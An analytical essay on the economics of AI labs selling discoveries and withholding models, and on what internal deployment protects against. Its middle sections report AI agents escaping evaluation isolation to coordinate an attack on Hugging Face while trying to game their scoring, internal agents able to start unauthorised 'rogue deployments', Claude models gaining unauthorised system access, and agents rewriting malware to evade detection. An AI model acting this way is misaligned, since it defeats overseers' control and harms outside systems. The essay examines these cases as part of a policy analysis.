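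Convincing drug companies that a lab's drug candidates are worth a higher price would take years of trial results. A lab could speed this up by taking its first candidates through phase 2 itself, which would cost a few hundred million dollars, a small sum for a company the size of Anthropic. Drug companies would then have some reason to pay more for the next batch.

### If there were far more candidates

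Another reply is that a frontier model could design thousands of drug candidates, so even a low price for each would add up. Designs now cost almost nothing to make, and Divergence Labs, for example, designed 35,000 antibodies in a month.

Testing is still slow and expensive, so when AI makes design easier, laboratory and clinical testing becomes the bottleneck. This hurts an AI lab that sells untested ideas, because its customers can rent models from its competitors and produce more ideas than they can test.

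Drug companies' budgets are another limit. At $2 billion per approval, the lab's customers would together have to spend about $17 billion a year to take 83 candidates a year through trials. The twenty largest drug companies spend around $150 billion a year on research and development. If the lab's molecules were better than what they have now, they could afford the trials by dropping some of their own projects. They couldn't afford trials for a thousand candidates a year, and trials would run short of patients before reaching that number.

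With so many drugs, the lab would also begin to compete with itself. Only a limited number of diseases could support $2 billion a year in spending on a new treatment. A second drug for the same disease takes sales from the first, and insurers use the competition between the two makers to negotiate lower prices.

### If the model worked in every field

The strongest argument for the discovery business is that a lab pays to train a frontier model once and can then use it to look for medicines, materials, algorithms and profitable trades. Isomorphic can spread its costs only over molecules. The $20 billion in the royalty calculation should therefore be compared with the combined income from every field.

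Incomes from different fields do add up, but the sums available in the other fields are mostly small, and the theorems have earned nothing. Universal Display's royalties and licence fees, about $260 million in 2024, are among the highest anyone has earned from new materials, and it would take about 77 such companies to reach $20 billion. A better scheduling formula is worth perhaps $120 million a year to Google, but it would be worth less to a lab without customers, which has fewer computers to schedule.

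A lab that somehow took in as much as the Medallion fund does from trading, Universal Display does from materials and Insilico did from drugs in 2024 would have revenue of about $7 billion a year, about 95% of it from trading. That would cover a third of the cost of frontier training.

These results predate frontier models that could do much science, so they may be a poor guide to what a much better model could earn. A lab might reasonably hope to discover something like a room-temperature superconductor or a treatment that slows ageing, which could be worth more than all of these results combined. It would still have to prove that the discovery works, manufacture or license it, and defend the patents, and it would need to pay its computing suppliers in the meantime.

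### What a smaller or slower lab could afford

Drug royalties can cover training much more easily when it costs less. This table uses a good royalty of $200 million a year per drug (10% of $2 billion in sales) and a more typical one of $40 million (8% of $500 million).

| Yearly cost | Example | Drugs needed at $200 million each | Drugs needed at $40 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $170 million | DeepSeek's infrastructure in 2025 | 1 | 4 |
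| $1 billion | – | 5 | 25 |
| $2.8 billion | DeepSeek's infrastructure at its 2026 rate | 14 | 70 |
| $20 billion | frontier research without customers | 100 | 500 |

A lab that spent $170 million a year on computing could pay for it without waiting for royalties. Incyte's deal with Genesis and Lilly's with Insilico together brought in $235 million upfront, so two similar deals each year would cover the computing, though they might not pay for much else. Partners expect laboratory work in return, and at Recursion that work used up nearly all the partnership revenue in 2025. A lab of this size would be a lot like today's AI biotechs, but with a more general model.

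If frontier training cost $1 billion a year, the lab would need about 26 drug candidates to enter trials and two to win approval each year, assuming the typical royalty. That would be exceptional for a drug-discovery company, but it is conceivable. A few rich investors and one very successful drug could sustain the lab for a long time.

How much a lab gives up by falling behind the frontier depends on how far behind it falls, but the delay also makes training less expensive. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every eight months as methods improve. At that pace, a lab would need an eighth of the computing to match a model the frontier labs trained two years earlier. A $1 billion training run would then cost about $125 million, even if chip prices didn't fall.

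If a lab were two years behind leaders that rent their models to everyone, drug companies would already have used an equally good model for two years. They would have found most of the disease genes and blood markers that the lab could find with its model. The lab would do better designing molecules, because there are so many possible ones that its model could still produce something new and patentable. It would do better still with private data from its own laboratory, which is the advantage Periodic and Lila are trying to build.

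A lab that is content to stay behind the frontier may not need to train its own model from scratch. DeepSeek gives away its weights, so a discovery company can download a capable general-purpose model, train it further on its own experiments, and spend the rest of its money on chemists and trials. That would probably be the most profitable way to sell discoveries on a small budget, although competitors could download the same model.

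## What keeping the model unreleased protects against, and what it does not

Even a lab that can't support itself by selling discoveries may want to withhold a model because it thinks release would be dangerous. Mills (2026), drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported in *Scoop* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some of them favour keeping those models inside the companies and giving outsiders products for science, mathematics and business instead, which would be close to selling discoveries.

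An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Keeping a model unreleased removes most of the danger from customers and competitors, but little of the danger from the model's own actions.

### Misuse by customers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude to automate much of a campaign against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected their malware, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer detected it.

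A lab that sells only molecules has no anonymous users. Isomorphic works with only a few large drug companies, so its staff can examine every request.

Withholding a model protects the public most when the model is well ahead of everything else on sale, because otherwise people can turn to another one. In May 2026 Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some of them at military institutions, covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. When Claude refused to help with sensitive virus research, the platform sent the request to a competitor's more permissive model.

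Strong safeguards on a released model can provide some of the same protection. Anthropic found no malicious use of Fable, its best public model, apart from one case of copying. But Fable had been on sale for less than three months, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it detected.

An unreleased model can also have many users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that until April 2026, about 50,000 people working on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, many of them contractors, could use its models with the biological weapons filters off. A few contractors also exploited a flaw to gain access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then offering only to selected organisations. Anthropic reviewed the unfiltered conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it admitted that a malicious person could probably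 have got a job with one of its vendors.

### Copying

A competitor can train its own model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had traced further campaigns to seven labs. The largest was Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), also describes the practice.

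Keeping the model unreleased almost completely prevents distillation. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which was available to the general public. A company that buys a molecule sees only the result, without the reasoning behind it. A partner that received thousands of antibody designs might train a small antibody model on them, but it could not reproduce a general-purpose model from those designs.

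Keeping the model unreleased protects the public as well as the lab's profits, because a distilled copy doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic's experiments suggest that a copy can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about either subject.

A thief could still steal the weights of an unreleased model. A lab that doesn't serve its model to the public has fewer computers to defend, but the weights are just as valuable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Mythos as capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and says the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

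### Spread of a flawed model

When a lab releases a model with a hidden flaw, thousands of companies may build it into their work before anyone notices. The agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 ran mostly on a model that OpenAI had kept internal. But according to Redwood Research, roughly 5% of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also released to the public. So a model available to customers would join other agents in a serious attack, at least under the conditions of that test.

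If only the lab runs the model, customers are not exposed to such a flaw, and the lab can stop every copy at once. This is a very large gain over publishing weights, which nobody can recall. The gain over selling access is smaller, because a lab can also withdraw a model from its API within hours. Keeping the model unreleased mainly avoids the damage that outside use could do before anyone finds the flaw, though outside users may help find it sooner.

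A flaw can also spread from an unreleased model into released ones. Anthropic doesn't plan to release its internal Model 2, but staff use it and Mythos 5 heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If Anthropic trains its next public model on some of that data, customers could be exposed to Model 2's flaws without ever using Model 2.

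### What the model can do inside the lab

A lab that sells designs has to run its model a lot, often as an agent. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. Drug and materials companies want agents that can also order supplies and run experiments, and Anthropic is testing a shared standard for agents that operate laboratory devices. A lab could avoid much of this use by only studying the model's internals, an approach called microscope AI, but it would give up most of the discoveries that companies now pay for.

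The Hugging Face attack began in one of OpenAI's own evaluations. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, because many had impossible tasks and hoped to cheat. They broke into Hugging Face even though it was not a customer of the internal model.

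A discovery lab would give its agents similar problems. It might ask thousands of them to find a molecule that passes a certain test, when no such molecule exists or the test has a loophole. Anthropic has found that training tasks that reward cheating, or that a model can't solve without it, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour.

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected this limit to become less reassuring within months as the agents improved.

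Labs may also take less care with models that customers never see. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) argues that a lab makes a public model safe partly to protect its reputation and sell a better product, and that these incentives are weaker for internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that staff sometimes work with versions that lack the usual safety filters. Model 2 had not gone through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests when the company described it in August. If a lab runs its most thorough checks just before release, it may never run them on a model it doesn't plan to release.

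### Dangerous discoveries

Some discoveries are dangerous even if only the lab can run the model. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported an experiment with their in-house drug design model. The model normally penalised toxic molecules, and they changed it to reward toxicity. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted would be more poisonous. The scientists never made any of them, but the model had designed them without anyone outside the company having access to it.

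Customers can also order something harmful without saying so. The cases Anthropic reported in September include a researcher who redesigned toxins for a national programme and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Another researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules that might cause paralysis or relieve pain. Pain relief is a real medical use of such molecules (the painkiller ziconotide copies a cone snail toxin), so a lab can't simply refuse all such work.

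Selling designs gives the lab a better chance of catching a harmful order than selling access does. The lab knows who the buyer is, its own scientists see the target, and it can hold back the result. An access provider has to make the same judgement automatically, millions of times a day. But the lab can't withdraw a molecule after delivering it, and patenting the molecule would make public how to produce it.

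Relying on discoveries for revenue also gives a lab a reason to sell things it should keep secret or give away. Anthropic could publish its lattice cryptography results because it earns its money from access to its models. A lab that depended on selling discoveries and was short of cash would find it harder to turn down a spy agency's offer for a working attack on encryption.

### What outsiders lose

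Anyone with a subscription can test a released model, and researchers regularly report failures that its developer missed. With an unreleased model, researchers have to rely on what the lab tells them, as drug researchers already do with IsoDDE.

Anthropic's incidents in the summer of 2026 show how little a lab can disclose about its models. After the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, a member of the US Congress asked for details. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether those three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic also asked a Claude model to review part of its August risk report against internal documents. Claude objected that the company had blacked out an entire incident, one of the most informative about how its models behave, and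 Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

The owner also learns things nobody else knows, including how capable AI has become. Stix and colleagues worry that a company could use a private model to speed up its own AI research, pull far ahead, and gain enormous economic and political power before any government noticed. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release.

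A lab that sells discoveries would reveal some of its progress through them. An outsider who saw the lab license ten good drug candidates in a month could guess that its model had improved. But the lab chooses what to sell, and it could keep a better training method for itself.

### Whether discovery revenue reduces the pressure to release

Keeping the model unreleased probably protects the income of a lab that sells molecules, as it does for Isomorphic. Such a lab also has no subscribers waiting for a new version. A chatbot company can lose customers within weeks of falling behind, but a drug company with a molecule in trials doesn't care whether the lab's model is the latest.

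Keeping the model unreleased is difficult because discovery revenue arrives late and unevenly, while the lab could rent out the model at any time. Suppose a small lab spends $300 million a year and received $320 million in upfront payments last year but only $90 million this year. Five drug companies each offer $50 million a year to run its model. By accepting, the lab could turn a $210 million shortfall into a $40 million surplus without finding another molecule.

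Those offers are realistic. The drug company GSK committed $50 million upfront for access to cancer models from the start-up Noetik, and Lilly pays Chai Discovery a yearly fee in the mid-eight figures to use its models, according to Bessemer Venture Partners. GSK's upfront commitment is more than either Lilly or Novartis paid Isomorphic at signing.

A lab that started selling access would also find it hard to return to selling only discoveries. A drug company that can run the model has less reason to buy molecules from the lab, and its competitors will ask for the same access. The lab would then depend on access fees, even if it had meant to sell access for only a year.

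According to Contrary Research, Lila Sciences was built to license or transfer its discoveries to partners, but by October 2025 it had begun offering some of them access to its platform. Its deal with Amazon followed a year later. The drugmaker Lilly now lets smaller biotechs use its in-house models through its TuneLab programme, which Drug Discovery News describes as a way to make Lilly's technology an industry standard. In January 2026 Lilly extended the offer to more than 1,300 biotech customers of the software company Benchling (2026). Participants contribute data that improve the models, so even a company with plenty of drug income can have a reason to give others access to them.

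DeepMind and Isomorphic went the other way, from the freely available AlphaFold 2 to the closed IsoDDE. But DeepMind had never relied on AlphaFold for income, so it lost little by closing it. A lab that needed the income from a model to pay salaries would find closing it much harder.

Customers can also push for access to a model that a lab considers dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Organisations then lobbied for access for two months, and by early June Anthropic had extended it to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). That month it also put Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards, on general sale at twice the price of its Opus models. Anthropic had safety reasons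 for releasing in stages, but models of this class were limited to a few users for only about nine weeks.

On balance, discovery revenue probably reduces the pressure on a company like Isomorphic, which has a specialised model and patient owners. It would increase the pressure on a frontier lab, because the income would fall so far short of yearly costs of $20 billion that the lab would always be looking for more revenue.

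A frontier lab can more easily withhold a model if it sells access to a weaker one. Anthropic withholds Model 2 and funds it by selling access to its other models. One of the interviewed AI researchers expected labs to keep their largest models private and use them to train cheaper models for sale. A lab that does this can keep its best model private without earning anything from discoveries, but it still has to keep its public models competitive.

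### Rules that could hold a lab to it

A promise not to release a model matters most when breaking it would be profitable. The simplest place to put such a promise is the company's charter. The charter could require the consent of an independent board that holds no shares in the company before anyone outside the company could use the model. Shareholders can usually amend a charter, so the board would also need a veto over amendments.

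No leading lab appears to have such a rule. The nearest thing is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the trust and the board must approve a report if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to the risk other developers already create. The trust can demand an outside audit, but it had not done so by August. Anthropic can rewrite the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, less than three years after the first version.

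OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. Typically, this would apply when that project would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. OpenAI decides whether the condition is met, and it appears never to have decided that it was.

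Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, which implied that it would not release any earlier model. The company had investors' money and no customers to satisfy, but about a year and a half later, in November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the plan might change. His reasons were partly that developing superintelligence could take a long time and partly that he saw value in people encountering powerful AI.

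A contract with a customer could bind the lab more firmly. A drug company that pays $50 million for a molecule might require the lab to keep the model to itself for five years or refund the money. The drug company would have a strong reason to enforce this, since its competitors would otherwise get the same tool. But it could also waive the clause in exchange for access. No deal with published terms is known to include such a clause.

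Governments could make non-release a condition of a licence. American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, and only people who have passed a security check may handle them. Stix and colleagues draw on such rules to propose that AI labs decide in advance who may use an internal model and for what. They also propose a dedicated team to monitor its use and a board to oversee the decisions. The United States came closest to licensing models in January 2025, when it issued a rule requiring permission to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. The rule would not have stopped a lab from selling access.

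Any of these rules would need outside inspection. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), California, New York and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already require some reporting to regulators on internal use. The paper proposes what those reports should contain. Labs still largely set the terms when inspectors visit. The four companies in METR's review could drop out at any time without the public knowing, and could remove non-public information. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public details from what they published.

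Inspectors would also have to check whether the lab had quietly given anyone access. Everyone would notice a public sale, but nobody outside would see the lab give a login to one drug company or one intelligence agency. Inspectors would need the records of who had used the model, and even the lab may not know everyone who had. Only after a tip from outside the company did Anthropic learn that contractors had gained access to Mythos Preview.
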